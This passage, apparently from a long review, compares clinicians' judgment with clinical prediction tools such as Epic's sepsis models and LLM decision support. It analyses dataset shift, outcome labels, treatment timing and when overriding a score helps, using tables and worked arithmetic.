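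Later trials on written cases were more favourable. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians were given five cases and asked what to do for the patient rather than to name the disease, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial, clinicians who worked through diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration outscored those with conventional resources. This suggests that how doctors and the model worked together was part of the problem in the first trial, although the participants also differed. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit, but students have more to gain from advice than experienced doctors do.

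Evidence from real patients is less encouraging. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a randomized trial in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities from April to July 2025. The trial included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who are trained clinicians without a medical degree. About half of the officers had a language model built into the electronic record. The main outcome was whether experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days.

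Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the language model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, so neither is good evidence of an effect. Failures were also so rare that, even if the adjusted estimate is right, the model prevented only about one for every 200 patients.

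The officers in Kenya could examine and question their patients, unlike the physicians in the written-case trials. But the Kenyan trial had no group in which the language model decided alone, so it cannot show whether patients did better or worse when an officer rejected the model's advice.

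## How data shift and outcome labels separate the cases

Dataset shift and proxy labels explain much of the gap between the accuracy makers reported for their scores and what independent researchers measured, but less of the gap between clinicians and scores. In Minneapolis, doctors ranked patients better than a model built in the same hospital and trained on the same outcome. Doctors who used the cost score corrected little of its error, even though its label was a poor measure of need.

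### The cases side by side

Researchers compared clinicians with scores in four ways: by accuracy, added information, the results of overrides and the effect on patients. The last column of the table gives the kind of comparison in each case. Where a score has no published training label, the second column gives the outcome researchers used to test it.

| Case | What the label recorded | Did clinicians' actions create it? | Difference between development and use | What clinicians could see and the model could not | Comparison made |
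|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, version 1 | Billing code, dated from a clinician's intervention | Yes | Large: three organizations, then hundreds of hospitals | Patient's appearance and story | Accuracy, indirectly, from order times; effect on patients in one trial |
| Epic Sepsis Model, version 2 | Sepsis-3 | Partly, through cultures and antibiotics | Small where hospitals retrained it | Patient's appearance and story | Accuracy, indirectly, from order times |
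| Sepsis tools and LASSO model, Minneapolis | Sepsis code at discharge | Yes | Large for the standard tools, none for LASSO | Appearance, story, ambulance crew's account | Accuracy, directly |
| NEWS2, Stockholm ambulances | Sepsis-3 within 36 hours | Partly | Moderate: a general score used for suspected infection | Appearance, story, home | Accuracy, directly |
| Epic Deterioration Index, Yale | Death or move to intensive care | Partly, through transfers | Unclear | Nurses' worry | None with clinicians |
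| CONCERN | Death, arrest, transfer, rapid response call or sepsis | Partly | None in the trial | The reason for a nurse's worry | Effect on patients |
| Cost score | Total medical cost | Yes, together with access to care | Small | Home life, control of illness | Overrides, roughly |
| Heart attack model | Test result | Partly: doctors chose whom to test | Small | Unrecorded symptoms, patient's wishes | Decisions against predictions that doctors had not seen |
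| Bleeding score | Urgent procedure, death or readmission | Partly | Moderate | Use of blood thinners, for example | Added information |
| Bail algorithm | Missed court date or new arrest | No, but only released defendants have an outcome | Not measured | Little beyond a written report | Overrides |

Clinicians look best in Minneapolis, where doctors' diagnoses defined the outcome, the standard tools came from other settings, and the doctors were at the bedside. The bail judges did badly where the outcome was an observed event and they knew little beyond the file. These features change together, so ten cases cannot show which of them matters. Only the Minneapolis and Stockholm studies compared clinicians' recorded suspicion of a condition with a score on the same patients, and they reached opposite results.

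### Changing one thing at a time

Comparisons are more informative when they change one thing and hold most others fixed. Kamran and colleagues changed which scores they counted, and Lyons and colleagues ran version 1 of Epic's model in nine hospitals. Dutta and colleagues varied the definition of sepsis and the group of patients, while Currey and Tarabichi tested both versions of the model in an emergency department.

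| What changed | What stayed the same | AUROCs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last score that counted: at discharge, or before the patient met the sepsis criteria | Version 1, stays, definition | 0.87 and 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Hospital: best and worst of nine | Version 1, definition | 0.72 and 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Patients: all visits, or only those admitted from the emergency department | Version 2, hospitals, definition | 0.89 and 0.75 | 0.14 |
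| Version of the model | Emergency department, definition | 0.90 and 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Definition of sepsis: SEP-1 or Adult Sepsis Event | Version 2, visits | 0.94 and 0.85 | 0.09 |

Version 1's AUROC of 0.63 in the 2021 Michigan test was 0.13 below the bottom of Epic's range. Changing the hospital, the patients or the last score that counted can shift an AUROC by at least that much, so any one of these changes could explain the whole drop. The differences can't be added because the changes overlap. The 0.25 difference is also probably too large, because the model scored patients with and without sepsis for very different lengths of time.

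The largest difference in the table comes only from changing when the analysis stops counting scores. The patients and the definition of sepsis are the same.

### Four kinds of dataset shift

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, sort the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. To work out what such a change does to a risk score, it helps to write X for the predictors and Y for the outcome:

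P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) describes which patients the hospital treats. P(Y | X) is the risk for a patient with a given record, which a risk score is meant to estimate.

A change in patient mix alters P(X). The formula may still give every patient the right risk, but its AUROC can fall because the new patients resemble one another more. This probably explains version 2's lower AUROC among patients admitted from the emergency department. Malcom reports that version 1 did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients, and patient mix probably explains some of that variation too.

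Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes that had an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. But models do not always perform worse at safety-net hospitals, since Version 2 had its highest AUROC in the four-system study at one.

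A change in outcome frequency alone has a simpler effect. If patients with sepsis look the same everywhere, and so do patients without it, every patient's odds change by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × (new frequency odds / old frequency odds)

In the nine-hospital study, sepsis occurred in 4.0% of encounters at hospital C, where the AUROC was 0.72, and 12.0% at hospital A, where it was 0.54. The difference in sepsis frequency cannot directly cause the difference in AUROC. If nothing else differed, every patient's odds of sepsis would be 3.3 times as high at A, so a 10% risk at C would be a 27% risk at A, but the ranking of patients and the AUROC would stay the same. The higher frequency must accompany some other difference, such as a different mix of illnesses.

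*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) argues that differences in how common a disease is mainly harm calibration, and that developers can easily correct for them in simple linear models. According to the paper, the real difference between sites is how often each cause of the disease occurs. Sepsis might mostly follow urinary infections at one hospital and chemotherapy at another. The signs of sepsis would then differ as well as its frequency, so multiplying everyone's odds by a constant would not help.

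The frequency of sepsis also doesn't explain why version 2 needed such different thresholds. A model that a hospital retrains on its own patients should tend to give higher scores where sepsis is more common. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth, even though sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan.

Changes in clinical practice can alter P(Y | X) by changing what an entry in the record means. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more in a predictive model than the result did. If a hospital adds one of those tests to a routine order set, scores may rise even if the patients are no sicker. Version 1 was vulnerable to this because antibiotic orders raised its score. A hospital that gave antibiotics freely could have had more alerts for that reason alone, but the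 comparison of nine hospitals did not separate this effect from patient mix.

The definition of the outcome, Y, can also change. Epic took version 1's label from ICD-9 codes, and US hospitals later switched to ICD-10. An analysis of claims from more than 18 million adults, also cited by Finlayson and colleagues, found that one in six diagnostic categories changed in frequency by more than 20% at the switch. Researchers who tested version 1 in 2018 or later therefore could not have reproduced Epic's label exactly.

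These changes usually happen together, according to *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022). COVID-19 is an example. Finlayson and colleagues write that Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because a change in patients' demographics, which would be a change in patient mix, had caused spurious alerts. They add that the shift fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a change in P(Y | X).

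Both explanations are plausible. Wong, Cao and colleagues only counted the extra alerts, so nobody has shown how many were spurious. A coauthor of the letter chaired the committee that switched the alerts off, and the word "spurious" may reflect that committee's judgment.

*Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (2025) points out that change can also be gradual or seasonal. Michigan's nurses noticed the sudden rise in alerts within weeks. They would have been much less likely to notice a slow change between 2013, when Epic's training data began, and 2018, when the hospitalizations in the Michigan test began.

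### What the labels recorded

Developers decide what a score will predict when they choose its training label. The label researchers use to test the score also affects whether doctors or the score appear to be right.

Billing codes and costs come from the payment system, so they can change when payment rules do. After Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and sepsis recorded on admission rose 3.8-fold, according to research that Finlayson and colleagues cite. Reported mortality among these patients fell at the same time, probably because hospitals had started to use the codes for milder cases. A model trained before the change would have appeared to miss many cases after it, even if the patients were the same. Cost also depends on who gets care, which is why the cost score understated Black patients' illness.

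Some developers use a clinician's action as the label. The model in *Machine Learning Models for Analysis of Vital Signs Dynamics* (2019) used three routine measurements to predict sepsis four hours before the attending physician decided to start antibiotics. Such a model can give an early warning, but it cannot learn to recognize sepsis that doctors never treat, because those patients are labeled as not having sepsis in its training data.

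A consensus definition such as Sepsis-3 combines measurements of the body with clinicians' orders. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance of deep-learning-based sepsis* (2025) describes retrospective labels for sepsis as hard to replicate, and even two studies of version 2 seem to have applied Sepsis-3 differently. Wong, Currey and colleagues describe counting antibiotics from 72 hours before the culture to 24 hours after it, the reverse of the time windows in Dutta and colleagues, and they required at least two doses. Unless this reversal is a slip in the wording, the two studies counted different patients under the same definition.

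Using discharge diagnoses as the outcome favours doctors over a risk score, because doctors help make those diagnoses. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis. Doctors suspect it in 70 of them, and a score flags 70 independently of the doctors. The hospital records a sepsis diagnosis for 63 of the 70 patients the doctors suspected, but for only 6 of the other 30. A study using these diagnoses would count 69 cases. Doctors would have suspected 63 of them, a sensitivity of 91%, while the score would still have flagged about 70%. The doctors would appear much better even though they and the score had each identified 70 of the 100 patients with sepsis.

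Observed events, such as deaths and missed court dates, leave less room for opinion, but they can still depend on the decision under study. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, and a ward patient goes to intensive care only if someone sends him there.

### When clinicians would start treatment

An accurate label may still mark the wrong moment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), the 153 clinicians surveyed would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Gary Weissman and colleagues ran the survey because they suspected that Sepsis-3 places the onset too late to guide treatment, which might help explain why there is so little evidence that sepsis models are useful at the bedside.

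Suppose a patient meets the definition at 20:00. The average respondent would have started antibiotics at 13:00. An alert at 17:00 would count as a success with three hours of warning, but it would come four hours after the respondent wanted to treat. If the patient's own doctors were equally quick, the alert would not help them, and a hospital that used it as the signal to start treatment would delay antibiotics.

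Developers can correct for part of this by moving the label earlier. According to *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (2026), the label in the public dataset from the PhysioNet 2019 sepsis challenge turns positive six hours before the estimated onset. Six hours is within the survey's confidence interval, so the earlier label could remove most of the average gap. But a model that flags the patient only in the last of those six hours can still count as correct.

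All eight cases in the survey were sepsis, so the survey did not measure how often the same clinicians would have treated patients without it.

The meaning of the seven hours also depends on how researchers date the onset. Dutta and colleagues dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the first culture or antibiotic. By that rule, the survey's respondents would have treated the patients seven hours before the patients' own doctors ordered either. This could mean that the real doctors were slow, or that sepsis is easier to recognize in a vignette. If researchers instead date onset from when the record shows every criterion, some of the real patients may already have been on antibiotics.

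### When an override helps

Shift and poor labels make a score less accurate, but it does not follow that clinicians should overrule it. Suppose a patient has a low score and a clinician wants to treat her anyway. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the condition, and C the cost of treating one who does not, which is the cost of a false alarm. If p is the risk among patients whom clinicians override in this way, the average gain from each override is:

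pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when:

p > C / (B + C)

If B is nine times C, overriding low scores produces a net gain only when the risk among the overridden patients is above 10%. Suppose clinicians override 30 low scores. If 12 of the patients (40%) have sepsis, the overrides gain 108C from those patients and lose 18C on the others, for a net gain of 90C. If only one patient (3%) has sepsis, they gain 9C and lose 29C, for a net loss of 20C. With three sepsis cases, the gains and losses are equal. Dismissing high scores produces a net gain only when the risk among the dismissed patients is below 10%.

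Whether the alerts are worthwhile also depends on the benefit of a true alert (B) and the harm of a false one (C), and people disagree about both. Kamran and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that a PPV of 60% might be a reasonable compromise between alert fatigue and better decisions. If 60% were the break-even point, C would be one and a half times B. Version 1's PPV of 12% at Michigan would be far too low by that standard, but just high enough if B were nine times C.

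Even 12% is too generous, because only 2.6% of the flagged stays involved a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics anyway.

A better score makes it harder for an override to be worthwhile. The likelihood ratio of a clinician's suspicion is how many times as common it is in patients with sepsis as in those without. For an override to help, this ratio must satisfy:

likelihood ratio > (C / B) × (patients without sepsis / patients with sepsis)

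The counts on the right cover only patients with low scores. The table applies this to published results, again with B nine times C.

| Model and hospital | Ratio needed if there is no score | Ratio needed to override a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Version 2, Michigan | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Version 2, MetroHealth | 6.1 | 14.7 |

A low score from version 1 should hardly have changed a Michigan doctor's mind. The ratio needed between the rate of suspicion in patients with sepsis and the rate in other patients was below two with or without that score. Version 2 roughly doubled the ratio needed at Michigan and more than doubled it at MetroHealth. The ratios at MetroHealth are higher partly because sepsis was rarer there.

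An estimate of 50 or more from the Minneapolis doctors had a likelihood ratio of about 5.5. Suspicion that strong would easily justify overriding version 1 at Michigan, but it would be only about strong enough to override version 2 there and much too weak at MetroHealth. The 5.5 covers all patients in a resuscitation area, however. It might well be smaller among patients with low scores, because those with sepsis would tend to lack obvious signs.

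### Cases that do not fit neatly

Doctors corrected little or none of the cost score's error, so a poor outcome label is not enough to give clinicians an advantage. Dataset shift did not explain the racial gap, since the score's maker found the same gap in its national data.

The outcome label explains the score's error, but to do better than the score, a doctor also needs information that corrects the error and a chance to use it. These doctors may have had little of either.

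The proprietary Epic Deterioration Index had an average AUROC of 0.79 in independent tests, almost the same as Epic's 0.80, even though hospitals used it on patients far from where Epic developed it. The outcome label may explain this. A vendor and a hospital are likely to count much the same deaths and transfers, but they can disagree about who had sepsis and when it began.

Clinicians help create the deterioration label too, so the index's results suggest that a label's dependence on clinicians does not by itself make performance drop in external validation. A drop is more likely when the developer and the tester use different labels.

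The index's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so data shift probably affected it at some sites even though its average AUROC held up.

Accuracy improved with version 2 of the sepsis model, for which Epic changed the label and hospitals retrained the model to reduce shift. This is consistent with the whole explanation, but the inputs also changed, and trees replaced regression. Separating the effects of the label, inputs, and retraining would require running eight models on the same patients, one for each combination of old or new label, old or new inputs, and supplied or retrained weights. Including the change from regression to trees would raise the number to sixteen.

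Retraining also left large differences between hospitals, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Such differences would be expected when patient mix varies, since retraining can correct the model's weights but cannot make similar patients easier to tell apart. Local tuning could still matter a lot for calibration and threshold choice, neither of which affects the AUROC.

### Rival explanations

The most natural alternative explanation is private information, which clinicians have but the record does not contain. Researchers built the LASSO model in Minneapolis at the same hospital where they tested the doctors, and trained it on the same outcome they used to judge them. Dataset shift or a mismatched training label therefore cannot easily explain why the doctors' AUROC was still 0.06 higher. The doctors may have learned something from the patient's appearance or story, but the outcome also favoured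 them.

The bleeding study is stronger evidence of private information, although that information could rarely have changed the result. The bail judges also fit this explanation, since they had little private information and mostly did worse than the algorithm.

Weak models account for more of the clinicians' apparent success. In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis*, a LASSO regression model closed most of the gap between the doctors and the four standard tools. The University of Maryland School of Medicine concluded from the study that emergency physicians "are not obsolete" in the era of machine learning. That may be true, but this regression model was the strongest competitor the doctors faced in the study.

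Some models may predict sepsis better than version 2. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that version 2's AUROCs were generally lower than those reported for COMPOSER, TREWS and Sepsis Watch, but higher than those of SIRS, SOFA and qSOFA. This ranking is uncertain because the figures come from different patients and definitions. Comparing doctors' estimates with those of COMPOSER, TREWS or Sepsis Watch on the same patients would be a much harder test for the doctors than the Minneapolis study was.

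Biased outcome labels could explain some of the remaining differences between the cases, including part of the contrast between Minneapolis and Stockholm. Wong, Currey and colleagues describe manual review by physicians as the standard for judging automated sepsis labels. Such a review would remove the most direct form of bias if the reviewers did not know the score or the treating doctor's first estimate. Some bias would remain, because the chart would still reflect which tests the treating doctor chose to order.

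Selective publication could make the failures look more typical than they are. Hundreds of hospitals used version 1, but the pooled AUROC of 0.65 comes from only ten. A hospital that tested the model and found nothing surprising had less reason to write a paper. Many other hospitals had no result to publish because health systems commonly install these tools without testing them locally.

Selective publication is unlikely to explain version 1's shortfall in the nine-hospital study, which reported both good and bad results from one network, although that network may not be typical. The median AUROC was 0.69, and even the best hospitals reached only 0.72, below the bottom of Epic's range. In the four-system study, version 1 reached 0.84 at one site, in a sample that included many emergency patients who went home.

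Selection can also favor the models, because developers helped write the main studies of TREWS, COMPOSER and CONCERN, and a developer whose alert changed nothing may be slow to publish. Both kinds of selection can affect comparisons with clinicians. In Schriger's survey of one emergency medicine journal, most prospective studies of decision aids did not compare the aid with clinicians, so it is unknown how the doctors in those studies would have done.
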